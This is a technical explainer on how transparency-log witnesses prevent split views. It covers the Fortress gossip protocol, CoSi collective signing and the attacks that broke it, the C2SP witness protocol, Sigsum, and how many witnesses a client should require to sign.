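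The protocol assumes that each user has one registered identity. In the version for messaging apps, the list of identities is the operator's own key directory. An operator that can invent users could control a third of the population. That would take 300 million false accounts if the log had 600 million honest active users, but only 5,000 if it had 10,000. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026) object in *Fortress* that the protocol therefore brings back a trusted third party, whoever vouches for identities. Brorsson and colleagues think the list of users should be public, which would let outsiders look for suspicious growth. If the users were AI chips, one company might own more than a third of them, so the limit could be exceeded without any false identities.

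### Contact lists and occasional meetings

Fortress, a protocol by Kucherenko and colleagues, relies on people the user already knows. It also works in rounds and sends its ordinary messages through the operator's server. In each round, the server sends every user a signed summary of the key directory, along with the data everyone should agree on, which could be a log's checkpoint. Each user signs what they receive, and the server forwards the signature to the user's contacts and to those contacts' contacts. Because every summary carries a round number, different sizes are not a problem. If the server signs two different summaries for the same round, those summaries are complete evidence of a split view.

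When a user loses their phone and gets a new one, it has a new key, which their contacts have to learn from somewhere. A dishonest server could tell Alice that Bob has a new phone, give her a false key for him, and then write to her in his name. Letting one friend vouch for the new key isn't safe, because an attacker who compromised that friend could introduce one false key, use it to vouch for another, and continue through the whole network.

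Fortress therefore has Alice accept Bob's new key only when more than half of Bob's contacts have signed a summary that contains it, using keys she already accepts. The contacts sign summaries as part of their normal messages in each round. Bob has to get the recent summaries and his contacts' keys from one person through a channel the server doesn't control, perhaps by meeting a friend and scanning a code. That person must not have changed keys in the last five rounds. If other contacts changed theirs very recently, Bob needs to check with them too.

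The server might try to hide a split by dropping messages or claiming that many people have new phones at the same time. In ordinary gossip, a missing message leads only to a warning, but in Fortress, the user gets in touch with the contact directly if a message is missing or an unusually high number of keys are unconfirmed. The two then compare the summaries they received, and if these differ, they have the server's signatures on both.

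Kucherenko and colleagues prove that within four rounds either all honest users have the same data or someone has evidence of misconduct that anyone can verify. They also prove that dishonest users cannot fabricate such evidence against an honest server. Both proofs assume that nobody can forge signatures, and the first also assumes that nobody can open one summary to two different keys for the same person.

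Fortress tolerates far fewer compromised users than the committee design. It allows the attacker to compromise at most one person in any neighbourhood, meaning a user's contacts and their contacts. If everyone had 50 contacts and these circles never overlapped, a neighbourhood would contain about 2,500 people, so the attacker could compromise at most about 1 user in 2,500. The attacker may copy the secret key from that person's phone, but the phone must keep running honest software.

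The protocol's other assumptions are also demanding. It assumes that everyone has the same number of contacts, that contact lists never change, and that users start with the correct keys for their contacts and their contacts' contacts. It also assumes that nobody replaces a key twice within five rounds, and that the attacker cannot intercept the direct meetings and calls or impersonate anyone in them. All users must be online in every round. If someone missed a round because their phone battery was flat, the protocol would have all their contacts try to reach them by other means.

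Kucherenko and colleagues say Fortress is not ready to deploy. They suggest later versions could drop the fixed timetable by accepting a new key whenever enough contacts have confirmed it, and adjust the majority rule to the length of each person's contact list. Allowing for more compromised users would be harder, because someone would first have to calculate how quickly the protection weakens as more users are compromised.

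## How does collective signing work?

In collective signing, a client accepts a checkpoint only after outside witnesses have signed it, whereas with ordinary gossip it accepts the checkpoint first and may learn of a conflict later. The committee protocol described above also requires signatures first, but it picks signers by lottery from among the users. Syta and colleagues instead proposed a fixed group of named witnesses in their protocol, CoSi, which they published in 2015 and revised in 2016.

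An authority that uses CoSi publishes its witnesses' public keys along with its own. Before it releases a new statement, such as a checkpoint, it sends the statement to the witnesses, collects their cosignatures and attaches them. The client can check the signatures offline, so an attacker gains nothing by controlling the client's only connection. Someone who has stolen the authority's key must also control as many witnesses as the client demands, or else show the false statement to an honest witness, who can publish it. That risk deters the attacker even if the witness doesn't recognise the statement as false.

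The drawback is that the authority has to reach its witnesses, perhaps all over the world, before it can release anything. This is workable for logs because one checkpoint covers a whole batch of entries. The group of witnesses also can't be open to everyone, or an attacker could enrol enough fake ones to meet the client's threshold. Anyone can gossip, though, so Syta and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

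### Many signatures in the space of one

The simplest approach is to attach every witness's signature separately. Syta and colleagues thought this practical for tens of witnesses, or perhaps a few hundred, but they had larger groups in mind, such as the operators of more than 1,000 top-level internet domains, who could witness the root of the domain name system. At 64 bytes per signature, 8,000 witnesses would add half a megabyte to every statement.

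CoSi avoids this by using Schnorr signatures, which can be added together. They rely on a group of numbers, or points on an elliptic curve, with a known starting element g. Anyone can compute gᵏ from k, but nobody can in practice get k back from gᵏ. The signer's secret key is a random number k, and the public key is K = gᵏ. To sign a statement S, the signer

1. picks a new random number v and computes the commitment V = gᵛ,
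2. computes the challenge t = H(V, S), where H is a hash function,
3. computes the response r = v − tk.

The signature is the pair (t, r). To verify it, the client computes gʳKᵗ. This equals gᵛ⁻ᵗᵏgᵗᵏ, which simplifies to gᵛ, so the client recovers V without learning v or k. It then hashes V with S and checks that the result is t.

If several witnesses use the same challenge, their responses add up to a valid response for a combined public key. This key is the product of the witnesses' public keys, and the combined commitment is the product of their commitments. The client does one ordinary Schnorr check, no matter how many witnesses signed.

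A dishonest witness could calculate its public key from another witness's so that the other key cancels out of the product of the public keys, and then sign for both. To prevent this, CoSi requires each witness to prove that it knows its secret key by signing its public key with it.

### A round with three witnesses

The authority leads the round and arranges the witnesses in a tree, so that each participant exchanges messages only with the few directly above and below it. A round has four phases:

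1. **Announcement.** The authority sends word down the tree that a round is starting. It can include the statement now, to give witnesses more time for slow checks such as rebuilding a piece of software from its source code.
2. **Commitment.** Each witness picks its random number and computes its commitment. It multiplies this by the commitments from the witnesses below it and passes the product up.
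3. **Challenge.** The authority hashes the final product with the statement and sends the challenge down.
4. **Response.** Each witness computes its response, adds the responses from below and passes the sum up.

Suppose witness 1 sits directly below the authority, with witnesses 2 and 3 below witness 1. To keep the numbers small, this example uses g = 2 and reduces products modulo 23 and exponents modulo 11. A real group would have about 2²⁵² elements. The authority signs separately, and the challenge is 4.

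| | Witness 1 | Witness 2 | Witness 3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key k | 3 | 4 | 9 | 5 (nobody holds this) |
| Public key K = 2ᵏ | 8 | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| Random number v | 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 (nobody holds this) |
| Commitment V = 2ᵛ | 13 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Response r = v − 4k | 6 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

Witnesses 2 and 3 send 4 and 9 to witness 1, which multiplies them by its own 13 modulo 23 and sends the result, 8, to the authority. The authority hashes 8 with the statement, gets 4 and sends it down to the witnesses. Witnesses 2 and 3 return 8 and 2. Witness 1 adds its own 6 to get 16, which is 5 modulo 11. The collective signature is the hash and this sum, (4, 5).

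The client multiplies the three public keys to get 9, then computes 2⁵ × 9⁴, which is 8 modulo 23. It hashes 8 with the statement, gets 4, and accepts.

Witness 1 can also check witness 2's response before passing it on. It has witness 2's public key and commitment, so it checks that 2⁸ × 16⁴ is 4 modulo 23. If the check fails, witness 1 can tell that witness 2 sent a wrong response.

### When a witness is missing

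If witness 3 is offline, the authority rebuilds the tree without it, restarts the round and records the absence in the signature. The client then multiplies only the first two public keys to get a combined key of 13. Because the signature shows which witness is missing, each client can apply its own rule. For example, a client that requires two witnesses accepts the signature, and one that requires all three rejects it. Before rebuilding the tree, the authority tries to contact the missing witness directly, because the witness above it might have falsely reported it offline.

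A witness that disappears between the commitment and the response causes more trouble, because its commitment is already part of the challenge and the others can't complete the signature without it. In the basic protocol, the authority has to start again, and a few malicious witnesses could make it do so repeatedly. Syta and colleagues suggest also hashing a Merkle tree of the individual commitments into the challenge. The authority could then remove the missing witness's commitment and prove that it hadn't invented that commitment afterwards.

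The authority records which witnesses signed, using the shortest of three forms: a list of those that didn't sign, a list of those that did, or one bit per witness. With the common Ed25519 curve, the signature is under 100 bytes if nearly all witnesses sign. In the worst case, it is about 64 bytes plus one bit per witness, or roughly 1,090 bytes for 8,192 witnesses.

The client also needs every witness's public key, which takes 256 kilobytes for 8,192 witnesses. That could be a problem for a small chip, though it matters little to a browser. Syta and colleagues therefore describe a version in which the client stores only the authority's key, the product of all the witnesses' keys, and the root of a Merkle tree containing them. The signature must then include the missing witnesses' keys and their inclusion proofs, so it grows quickly when many witnesses are missing.

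### The test with 8,000 witnesses

Syta and colleagues ran up to 33,825 witness processes on 32 machines in a test laboratory. They delayed messages so that a round trip between any two witnesses took 200 milliseconds, as it might between continents. With 8,192 witnesses, a signing round took slightly over two seconds on average across ten runs, and always less than three. (In their abstract, they give the time as under two seconds.) With more witnesses, rounds were noticeably slower, but mainly because each machine was running hundreds of witnesses at once.

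Collecting individual signatures was faster for small groups but became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. A third method, in which the witnesses jointly create and share a secret for every signature, became impractical beyond about 32.

The team also added CoSi to Google's software for certificate logs, which took 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work. Older clients could ignore the new signature. Like the other experiments, this one tested whether the software worked. One research group ran all the witnesses, so they didn't measure how hard it would be to find thousands of independent organisations or keep their servers online.

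### Forged cosignatures from overlapping rounds

CoSi's way of combining signatures turned out to be unsafe. In 2019 Drijvers and colleagues examined multi-signature schemes that need only two rounds of communication and don't use pairings, an operation on certain elliptic curves. According to *MuSig2*, they showed that every such scheme proposed by then was insecure if signers took part in several signing sessions at once. CoSi is a scheme of this kind, since its four phases make two round trips.

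The failed assumption was that an honest signer's answers in one session are useless in any other. A dishonest participant can open many sessions with the same honest signer and see its commitments in all of them before choosing its own. If it chooses them together in the right way, the honest signer's answers combine into a valid signature on a statement the honest signer never saw. Nick and colleagues describe the attack as practical on ordinary hardware, and Benhamouda and colleagues later found a much faster one.

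For a log, this would let an attacker make an honest witness appear to have cosigned a false checkpoint, without stealing the witness's key. A witness could protect itself by finishing each session before starting another, but then one stalled session would delay every log the witness served. Syta and colleagues had also suggested, but not built, a version in which witnesses complete the first two phases ahead of time. That would leave many sessions open at once, which the attack requires.

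One repair, MuSig, adds a preliminary round in which each signer sends a hash of its commitment, so nobody can choose a commitment after seeing the others. Another, Drijvers and colleagues' own scheme, mBCJ, keeps to two rounds, but its signatures are more than twice as large as Schnorr signatures. Navot and Tessaro later found that mBCJ fails a stricter test, which requires that signing sessions never yield more signatures than there were sessions. MuSig and MuSig2 pass this test.

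MuSig2, a two-round scheme by Nick and colleagues, has each signer send at least two commitments instead of one. The signers combine these using a multiplier that they compute by hashing everyone's commitments with the message. If an attacker changes its own commitments, the multiplier changes, and so does the honest signer's effective commitment, so the attacker can no longer choose its commitments against a fixed value. *BIP 327* specifies a variant of MuSig2 for Bitcoin.

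DEDIS, the research group that developed CoSi, instead switched to Boneh–Lynn–Shacham (BLS) signatures. Its page for the original software, *Collective Signing*, warns people not to use that software in other services and directs them to the replacement, which DEDIS's *BLS Collective Signing* describes. A BLS signature on S is H(S)ᵏ, where H now turns the statement into a point on the curve. Multiplying the witnesses' signatures gives a signature for their combined key, and the client verifies that signature with a pairing. The witnesses don't need random commitments, so one round trip is enough and the attack doesn't apply.

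The switch also had practical advantages. In a student report on a related system, Benz (2018) proposed BLS signatures because attackers could slow down or block the commitment step. He also considered CoSi's communication tree fragile and proposed a fixed three-level tree.

### Witnesses that never talk to each other

In 2020, Meiklejohn and colleagues started from CoSi but dropped the goal of thousands of witnesses. To make witnesses easy to recruit, they asked as little as possible of them. Each witness signs checkpoints separately with an ordinary signature and never communicates with the other witnesses. The client gathers the signatures and decides whether there are enough.

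The log and the witnesses go through these steps whenever there is a new checkpoint:

1. The log sends its new checkpoint to all the witnesses.
2. Each witness that is online verifies the log's signature and replies with the latest checkpoint it has stored for that log.
3. The log sends a consistency proof between the two.
4. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new checkpoint. If not, it can send both checkpoints and the failed proof to an auditor.

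To update, a client asks the witnesses for their most recent checkpoints. Each witness signs the ones it has and sends them. The client verifies the log's and the witness's signatures on each, then moves to the newest checkpoint that enough witnesses have signed.

In the four-entry example, a witness that had stored the public checkpoint with root abcd would refuse the victim's checkpoint with root abcx, because no consistency proof connects them. The operator would need a separate set of witnesses for each branch. Meiklejohn and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum quorum. If at most F of N witnesses are dishonest, the client must see at least (N + F + 1)/2 signatures, rounded up. Any two groups of that size share at least one honest witness, which would not sign both branches.

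With this quorum, a split view is provably impossible between a client and an honest mirror that use the same set of witnesses, unless someone forges a signature or finds a hash collision. The same is true of any two clients that share those witnesses with an honest mirror. The proof includes a mirror because someone must have the actual entries to establish what the log contains.

A second proof covers whether clients can keep moving forward. Dishonest witnesses may stay silent, so the honest witnesses online must be able to form a quorum on their own. With 25 witnesses, of whom 6 may be dishonest, the quorum is 16. At least 22 witnesses, or 88%, must then be online at any time. If nearly a third could be dishonest, as in many consensus protocols, every witness would have to be online all the time.

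This second result also assumes that messages arrive. In the protocol as written, the client must contact the witnesses itself, so an attacker in its network path can keep the client on an old checkpoint but can't make it accept a false one. The log could instead collect the signatures and deliver them with the checkpoint, as the current witness specification provides. The client could then check them offline, as in CoSi.

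### What separate signatures cost

Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated three situations on one workstation, with a 100-millisecond delay on all communication. One had many logs for different purposes sharing a few witnesses, one represented logs of encryption keys for messaging apps, and one resembled Certificate Transparency.

| | Many kinds of log | Messaging keys | Web certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
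| Witnesses | 25 | 97 | 25 |
| Dishonest witnesses allowed | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Signatures required | 16 | 55 | 15 |
| Minimum time online | 90% | 85% | 99% |
| Time for a quorum to accept a new checkpoint | 3.06 s | 0.30 s | 0.48 s |
| Time for a client to find a new valid checkpoint | 0.20 s | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| Data the client received | 65 kB | 145 kB | 17 kB |

Network delay accounted for nearly all the time. A witness needed about 6 microseconds to check a consistency proof and about 90 microseconds to sign a checkpoint. In the first situation, the log often had to repeat its request because too few witnesses were online to form a quorum.

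Witnesses that had been offline missed some checkpoints, so clients asked each witness for between 4 and 16 recent checkpoints, rather than just one, to improve the chance of a match. The figures in the table are for requests that succeeded at once for only half the logs. In the web-certificate setting, raising this to 90% took 10 checkpoints per witness and 44 kilobytes. If the log delivered one checkpoint with 16 signatures already attached, the client would need only about 1.1 kilobytes.

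### Which design suits which group

| | CoSi | Separate signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Size with 16 of 25 witnesses signing | About 70 bytes | 1,024 bytes |
| Size with all of 8,192 witnesses signing | Under 100 bytes | About 524,000 bytes |
| Coordination | All witnesses take part in the same round, with two round trips (one with BLS) | Each witness answers the log and clients independently |
| If a witness drops out | The authority may have to restart the round | The other signatures remain valid |
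| Choice of witnesses | The authority sets the group, and the client decides which members must have signed | Each client can choose its own group and rule |
| Suitable number of witnesses | Hundreds or thousands | Tens, perhaps a few hundred |

With a few dozen witnesses, CoSi saves about a kilobyte per checkpoint, but the witnesses must coordinate their signing and use a newer signature scheme to be safe from forgery. The saving isn't worth the added complexity for most software, and probably not for AI chips either, unless they have very little memory or bandwidth. CoSi becomes worthwhile only if hundreds of organisations are willing to serve as witnesses.

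Both designs let clients set rules more detailed than a minimum number of signatures. A browser maker might require its own witness's signature, as Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest for Chrome. Syta and colleagues suggest grouping witnesses by region and requiring enough signatures from enough regions. They also consider a phone maker that fears a government order to sign a secret update. Its phones could require signatures from half the witnesses for any update that installs automatically or while the phone is locked, but few or none if the owner unlocks the phone and starts the update. Witnesses then couldn't extort the company by refusing to sign.

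Separate signatures also make it easy for clients to choose entirely different witnesses, which weakens protection against split views. Meiklejohn and colleagues' proof applies only to parties that use the same set of witnesses. If one data centre's chips relied on ten witnesses and a monitor relied on ten others, an operator could show each group of witnesses a different branch, and every witness could honestly sign the only history it had seen.

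## What does a witness check before it signs?

Google's witnesses and others now in use sign separately, as Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed. They follow specifications from C2SP, a project in which cryptography engineers publish common formats. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* covers the exchange between log and witness, and *Transparency Log Cosignatures* covers the signature the witness returns. Each witness has a list of the logs it serves and their public keys. For each log, it needs to store only the latest checkpoint it signed.

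### One checkpoint, step by step

Suppose a witness last signed the log when it held A, B and C, with root abc. The operator adds D and wants a cosignature on the new checkpoint. The log sends the witness one web request containing

- the old size, 3,
- the consistency proof, [c, d, ab],
- the new checkpoint, which gives the log's name, the size 4 and the root abcd, with the log's signature.

The witness then

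1. looks up the log's name and verifies the signature with the key on its list,
2. checks that the old size is no larger than the new one,
3. checks that the old size equals the size of the latest checkpoint it signed for this log,
4. checks that the proof connects its stored root, abc, to abcd,
5. saves the new checkpoint in place of the old one,
6. signs the new checkpoint with the current time and returns the cosignature.

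If the witness has never signed for this log, the old size is 0 and there is no proof to check, so the witness signs any checkpoint that has a valid signature from the log.

When a check fails, the witness refuses with one of the standard error codes of the web:

| Code | Reason for refusal | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Not Found | The log's name is not on the witness's list | Nobody has arranged for this witness to serve the log |
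| 403 Forbidden | No signature matches a key the witness trusts for this log | A wrong key, or an impostor |
| 400 Bad Request | The old size is larger than the new one | A software error |
| 409 Conflict | The old size differs from the witness's stored size | The log has lost track of the witness, or is presenting another branch |
| 422 Unprocessable Entity | The proof does not connect the two roots | A faulty proof, or a rewritten history |
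| 409 Conflict | The sizes are equal but the roots differ | Two histories |

A conflict over the old size is usually harmless. If the connection drops after the witness has saved size 4 but before the cosignature reaches the log, the log still records the witness at size 3. The log's next request fails, but the witness's reply includes the current size, so the log can build a proof from size 4 and try again. A log with no record of the witness can send an old size of 0 to get the right one.

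A conflict between two roots for the same tree size is much more serious, because the log has signed both. The protocol requires the witness to refuse to sign, but doesn't require it to report the conflict to anyone. The witness may also keep a request whose proof fails, as possible evidence of misconduct.

The witness must save the new checkpoint before it replies, and it must not process another request between checking the stored size and saving the new one. Suppose requests for sizes 4 and 5 arrive together while the stored size is 3. The witness checks both against size 3, saves and signs size 5, then saves and signs size 4. Its record has gone back from five entries to four. The operator can then present a different fifth entry with a valid proof from size 4, and an honest witness will sign it despite having already signed the first version.

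### The attack again, with a witness

Now suppose the witness has signed the public checkpoint with root abcd, and the operator wants its cosignature on the victim's list, A, B, C, X. The operator can try several requests:

| What the operator submits | What happens |
|---|---|
| Old size 3, proof [c, x, ab], root abcx | 409, because the witness's stored size is 4 |
| Old size 0, no proof, root abcx | 409, for the same reason |
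| Old size 4, no proof, root abcx | 409, because the stored root at size 4 is abcd |
| Old size 4, a made-up proof, and a five-entry list A, B, C, X, E | 422, because no proof can connect abcd to this list |

The proof in the first row is valid because the victim's list extends A, B, C. The witness refuses to sign only because its latest recorded size is already larger than 3.

If the operator submits the victim's branch first, the witness signs abcx and later refuses abcd. The victim accepts X, but the public checkpoint lacks this witness's cosignature, which a monitor that requires it will notice.

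### What the signature covers

The witness signs a fixed header along with the time and the checkpoint. The header prevents anyone from passing a cosignature off as the log's own signature. In a design discussion, Sigsum (2021) warned against having logs and witnesses sign exactly the same text, which is dangerous if a witness uses one key for several logs.

A cosignature includes the time to prevent a slow-down attack, which Sigsum (2021) described the same month. In this attack, the operator shows the witnesses every checkpoint but keeps giving the monitor an old one, or gives it newer ones very slowly. X goes into the one real log and the client accepts it, but the monitor finds it much later or never. Nobody can prove misconduct afterwards, because neither the log nor the witnesses signed anything false. With the time in each cosignature, the monitor can insist on a recent one.

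A log with no new entries can still get a recent cosignature by resubmitting the same checkpoint. The sizes and roots match, so the witness signs again with a new timestamp. Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* tests whether witnesses are online by resending them the same one-entry checkpoint and expecting a fresh signature.

The specification allows two signature schemes, Ed25519 and ML-DSA-44. It recommends ML-DSA-44 for new deployments, and this scheme should also withstand quantum computers. A cosignature with its timestamp takes 72 bytes with Ed25519 and 2,428 bytes with ML-DSA-44, so sixteen cosignatures would grow from about 1.2 kilobytes to about 39. The client also has to store a public key of 1,312 bytes for each witness instead of 32. This is easily manageable in a browser but may matter for a small chip. CoSi's short collective signatures wouldn't solve the problem, because they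 rely on Schnorr and BLS signatures, which a quantum computer could also break.

### What one cosignature means

The definition is harder to apply to a witness's first signature for a log, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare. Möller raised this case in *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, posted to the Sigsum mailing list in November 2022. A series of cosignatures from one witness shows that the log has kept its earlier entries. But a client usually sees only one, and can't tell whether the witness has followed the log for years or started that morning. Möller suggested that a single cosignature is a claim about the witness, namely that it has seen this state of the log and can now detect a later contradiction.

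Dahlberg (2022) disagreed that a cosignature makes no claim about the log. He read it as "From my local vantage point, the log's state is append-only", though he accepted that this is trivial for the first checkpoint. He added that a cosignature means only that nobody has shown this witness a split view, so clients need cosignatures from several independent witnesses to be convinced that everyone sees the same log.

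Möller (2022) replied that a client with no other evidence has to treat the signature as the witness's first. He also thought the log's past mattered little when a client decides whether to accept an item. The client needs evidence that a witness has seen the item, so that the log can't later erase it unnoticed. In his next message, Möller described the cosignature as evidence that the log has published the item in a way that is hard to "un-publish".

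Sigsum later added timestamps to its cosignatures, and Möller then broke the meaning down into three claims by the witness:

- it has observed this tree, which this log published,
- at the stated time, this was the most recent tree it had seen from the log,
- the tree includes every entry from this log that the witness has ever cosigned.

All three can be true of a cosignature on the victim's branch. If a new witness receives abcx as its first checkpoint, it can honestly sign, and a client that requires only this witness will accept X. The witness provides protection afterwards by refusing to sign the public branch, so monitors that rely on this witness can no longer get a cosigned copy of the log without X.

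transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* makes a stronger claim, that a single witness is enough to prove a log append-only. That is true only of the history which the witness itself has seen, so Möller's version is safer for a client to rely on. In the 2022 exchange, Möller and Dahlberg both also expected a witness to raise an alarm if the log tried to drop an entry. The current protocol guarantees only that it will refuse to sign.

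Like Meiklejohn and colleagues' proof, Möller's argument depends on the client and the monitor sharing witnesses. He suggested having the log commit to a checkpoint before its operator can tell which witness is asking, which would make it harder for the operator to sort witnesses into two groups. The protocol now in use doesn't do this. The log contacts each witness at a known address, so a dishonest operator can choose which branch to send to each one.

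### Why a witness doesn't read the entries

A witness only compares root hashes and checks proofs, so it can refuse a second history without knowing what either history contains. In *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency*, a 2025 FOSDEM talk, a listener asked how a witness knows whether a release is legitimate. The speaker answered that it doesn't, and that it confirms only that the earlier entries are still present and unchanged.

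A witness usually doesn't know enough to tell whether a log entry is legitimate, whereas the owner of a signing key knows what they have signed and a firmware maker knows which versions it has released. Because this check is left to monitors, one witness can serve logs for many different purposes, but it may also sign a root whose entries nobody outside the log has seen. An organisation that keeps a full copy of the entries can use its signature to promise that too, but it has to tell clients separately what the signature means. If it also runs an ordinary witness with Ed25519, it must use a different key for each role.

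### When a witness forgets

A witness protects clients only as long as it keeps its record of what it has signed. Suppose its disk fails after it has signed abcd, and the staff restore a backup from the day before, when the log had three entries. The operator sends the victim's checkpoint with old size 3 and the proof [c, x, ab]. Every check passes, and an honest witness has now signed both branches. Venafi's log contradicted itself in 2017 after this kind of restoration.

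Losing the whole record is at least as dangerous, because the witness then treats every log as new and signs the first checkpoint it receives. If it keeps its old key, clients can't tell that it has lost its record. The safest course would be to retire the key too. Google warns people not to rely on its development witness, which it may reset at any time. It says it will not reset the data or change the keys of its more stable test witness without good reason.

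*Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* (Möller, 2025) describes a way to protect a log's signing key together with the record of its latest state. The TKey is a USB security device that can run small programs. The prototype stores the log's latest size and root on the device and won't sign a new state without a valid consistency proof. An attacker who takes over the computer the TKey is plugged into therefore can't make it sign a split view. The program derives the signing key partly from a random number in the same storage, so erasing the record also destroys the key. But someone who has the device and can copy its storage chip could still restore an earlier state.

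Möller has not yet built a version for witnesses. It would work much like the log version but would need to keep a record for each log and run much faster. The log version takes about 0.7 seconds to sign, so a similar program would manage fewer than two signatures per second.

### What it costs to run one

A witness needs very little storage. In Möller's prototype, a log's size and root take 40 bytes. With another 32 bytes to identify each log, records for 4,000 logs would take about 288 kilobytes, excluding software overhead. Google's test witness subscribes to a list of logs named "10qps-4klogs", which appears to mean up to 10 requests per second from up to 4,000 logs.

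Nobody seems to have published traffic measurements for a working witness, but the message formats allow an estimate. For a log of about 20 million entries, a request and its reply take about 1.5 kilobytes with Ed25519 signatures, or roughly 0.1 megabits per second at 10 requests per second. If the log and the witness both use ML-DSA-44, which *Transparency Log Checkpoints* recommends for logs too, the exchange takes about 8 kilobytes, or roughly 0.6 megabits per second at the same rate. These figures exclude connection overhead. Processing should not be a problem either, judging by Meiklejohn and colleagues' simulation.

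Running a full log takes far more computing resources than running a witness. *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that his company's certificate log, which he calls remarkably cheap to run, uses two processor cores, 300 megabytes of memory, 260 gibibytes of disk and about 250 megabits per second of bandwidth.

Keeping the key safe and the service online is harder. The protocol lets an operator put a relay, called a bastion, between the witness and the internet, so the machine holding the key isn't directly exposed. Delays also matter if the log collects cosignatures while its users wait. In *Witnessing for high-traffic log*, a mailing-list discussion, someone planning for a busy log wanted to avoid a delay of about 10 seconds because its users' software probably didn't allow for one.

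### Sigsum from submission to monitoring

Sigsum combines a log, witnesses, clients and monitors to find out how people use signing keys. Each 128-byte log entry, or leaf, contains a 32-byte checksum of the signed item, a 32-byte hash of the signer's public key, and the 64-byte signature that links the checksum to the key.

The signer, such as a software developer, submits the entry. The developer's tool hashes the release, signs it and sends the hash to the log, which hashes it again to get the checksum. According to an early Sigsum design document, this makes it hard to plant chosen text in the log, and the operator never sees the release. To limit spam, the log caps submissions from each internet domain, so the developer also publishes a key in the records of a domain they control.

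After adding the entry and collecting cosignatures, the log returns a proof, which the developer distributes with the release. The proof contains

- a hash of the log's public key,
- the hash of the signer's public key, and the signature,
- the log's size and root hash, with the log's signature,
- the cosignatures, each with its time and a hash of the witness's key,
- the entry's position and the hashes of its inclusion proof.

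The checksum isn't there, because the client can compute it from the release. The client already has the signer's public key and a trust policy that lists the accepted logs, the accepted witnesses and the quorum rule. It then needs no connection to the log or to any witness:

1. It hashes the release twice to get the checksum and verifies the signer's signature.
2. It rebuilds the leaf and uses the inclusion proof to compute the root.
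3. It compares this with the root in the proof and verifies the log's signature.
4. It discards cosignatures from witnesses that are not in its policy, verifies the rest and applies the quorum rule.

An attacker therefore gains nothing by setting up a thousand new witnesses, since the client ignores keys it doesn't know.

Small devices can do all of this. Möller's C library for these checks has fewer than 1,400 lines of code, and he has run it on the TKey, which has 128 kibibytes of memory. He used the library in a program for older systems that can check an ordinary signature but not a proof of logging, such as the Secure Boot feature of many computers. The device holds the key that the computer trusts, and signs an item only after verifying that it is in a log. This takes about 15 seconds. The computer still checks only a signature, so anyone who extracts the key from the device could make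 it accept an item that isn't in a log.

The monitor has to cover every log the policy accepts, because a client would accept an item from any of them. It picks out the entries with the key hashes it is watching and reports any that the owner doesn't recognise. If a project promises that it makes no secret releases, anyone can compare the log with the list of releases on its website. Others can also check claims about the releases themselves, for example by rebuilding a program from its source code and comparing the result with the published version.

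### An attacker who holds almost everything

The developers designed Sigsum to resist the attacker Nils described, who controls the signer's key, the distribution system, the log and some of the witnesses. The quorum rule determines how many witnesses the attacker may control. The early design document defines the system as secure if a monitor can discover every signed checksum that a client would accept. It assumes that nobody can forge signatures or find hash collisions, and concludes that the attacker can then at most deny service.

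This attacker's own witnesses can't form a quorum, so at least one honest witness has to sign the branch containing X. If the monitor's quorum requires that witness, the attacker has to show the monitor X or leave it without an acceptable checkpoint.

An attacker who controls the log can still deny service by refusing new entries. Nobody can then release anything that clients would accept, including an urgent security fix. The policy can list other logs as a fallback, but the monitor then has to watch those too.

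At the FOSDEM talk, someone asked whether requiring several people to sign each release would work as well. The speaker agreed that trusting several witnesses is somewhat similar, but pointed out that a log also lets people see every signature.

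## How many witnesses must sign?

A client's quorum must be large enough that a dishonest operator can't collect that many signatures for each of two histories, but small enough that the log can still get checkpoints signed when some witnesses refuse or are offline. Both limits depend on how many witnesses are dishonest, meaning they will sign whatever the operator sends them, or nothing at all.

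### Two quorums must overlap

Let n be the number of witnesses on a client's list, f the number that are dishonest, and k the quorum. We assume for now that the monitor uses the same list and quorum.

To deceive both, the operator needs k cosignatures on the victim's checkpoint and k on the public one, or 2k in total. There are only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n of them must have signed both. An honest witness never does that. The split view therefore fails if

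2k − n > f.

Meiklejohn and colleagues set the minimum quorum so that dishonest witnesses alone cannot get two conflicting views of the log signed. With ten witnesses and a quorum of seven, the operator needs 14 cosignatures, seven for each view. At least four witnesses must therefore sign both views, so the attack fails if only three are dishonest.

Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign. The other n − f must then be able to form a quorum without them, so the log keeps working only if

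k ≤ n − f.

Preventing split views requires 2k > n + f, and keeping the log running requires 2k ≤ 2n − 2f. Both conditions can hold only if n + f < 2n − 2f, which simplifies to n > 3f, meaning that fewer than a third of the witnesses are dishonest.

Honest witnesses are sometimes offline. If o of them are, the quorum can be at most n − f − o, and the same steps give n > 3f + 2o. An offline witness does less harm than a dishonest one because it can't sign a second history.

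### Möller's table

Möller (2023) worked out what quorum a client should require when the number of dishonest witnesses is unknown. He set k equal to the number of honest witnesses, the largest quorum they can fill by themselves, and looked for the smallest k at which a split view still fails. With f = n − k, the overlap condition becomes 2k − n > n − k, or k > 2n/3.

| Witnesses (n) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
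|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quorum (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Dishonest witnesses allowed (n − k) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With three witnesses or fewer, all of them have to sign, so one refusal or one broken server stops the log. Four is the smallest number that lets the log continue without one witness. If three of the four must sign, any two groups of signers share at least two witnesses, so one dishonest witness can't give two conflicting views enough signatures.

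A client with three witnesses could require signatures from only two, but one dishonest witness could then cause a split by signing both histories, if one honest witness signed the public history and the other signed the victim's. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) includes a test policy with this rule, and a comment in the file gives "reasonable reliability" as the reason.

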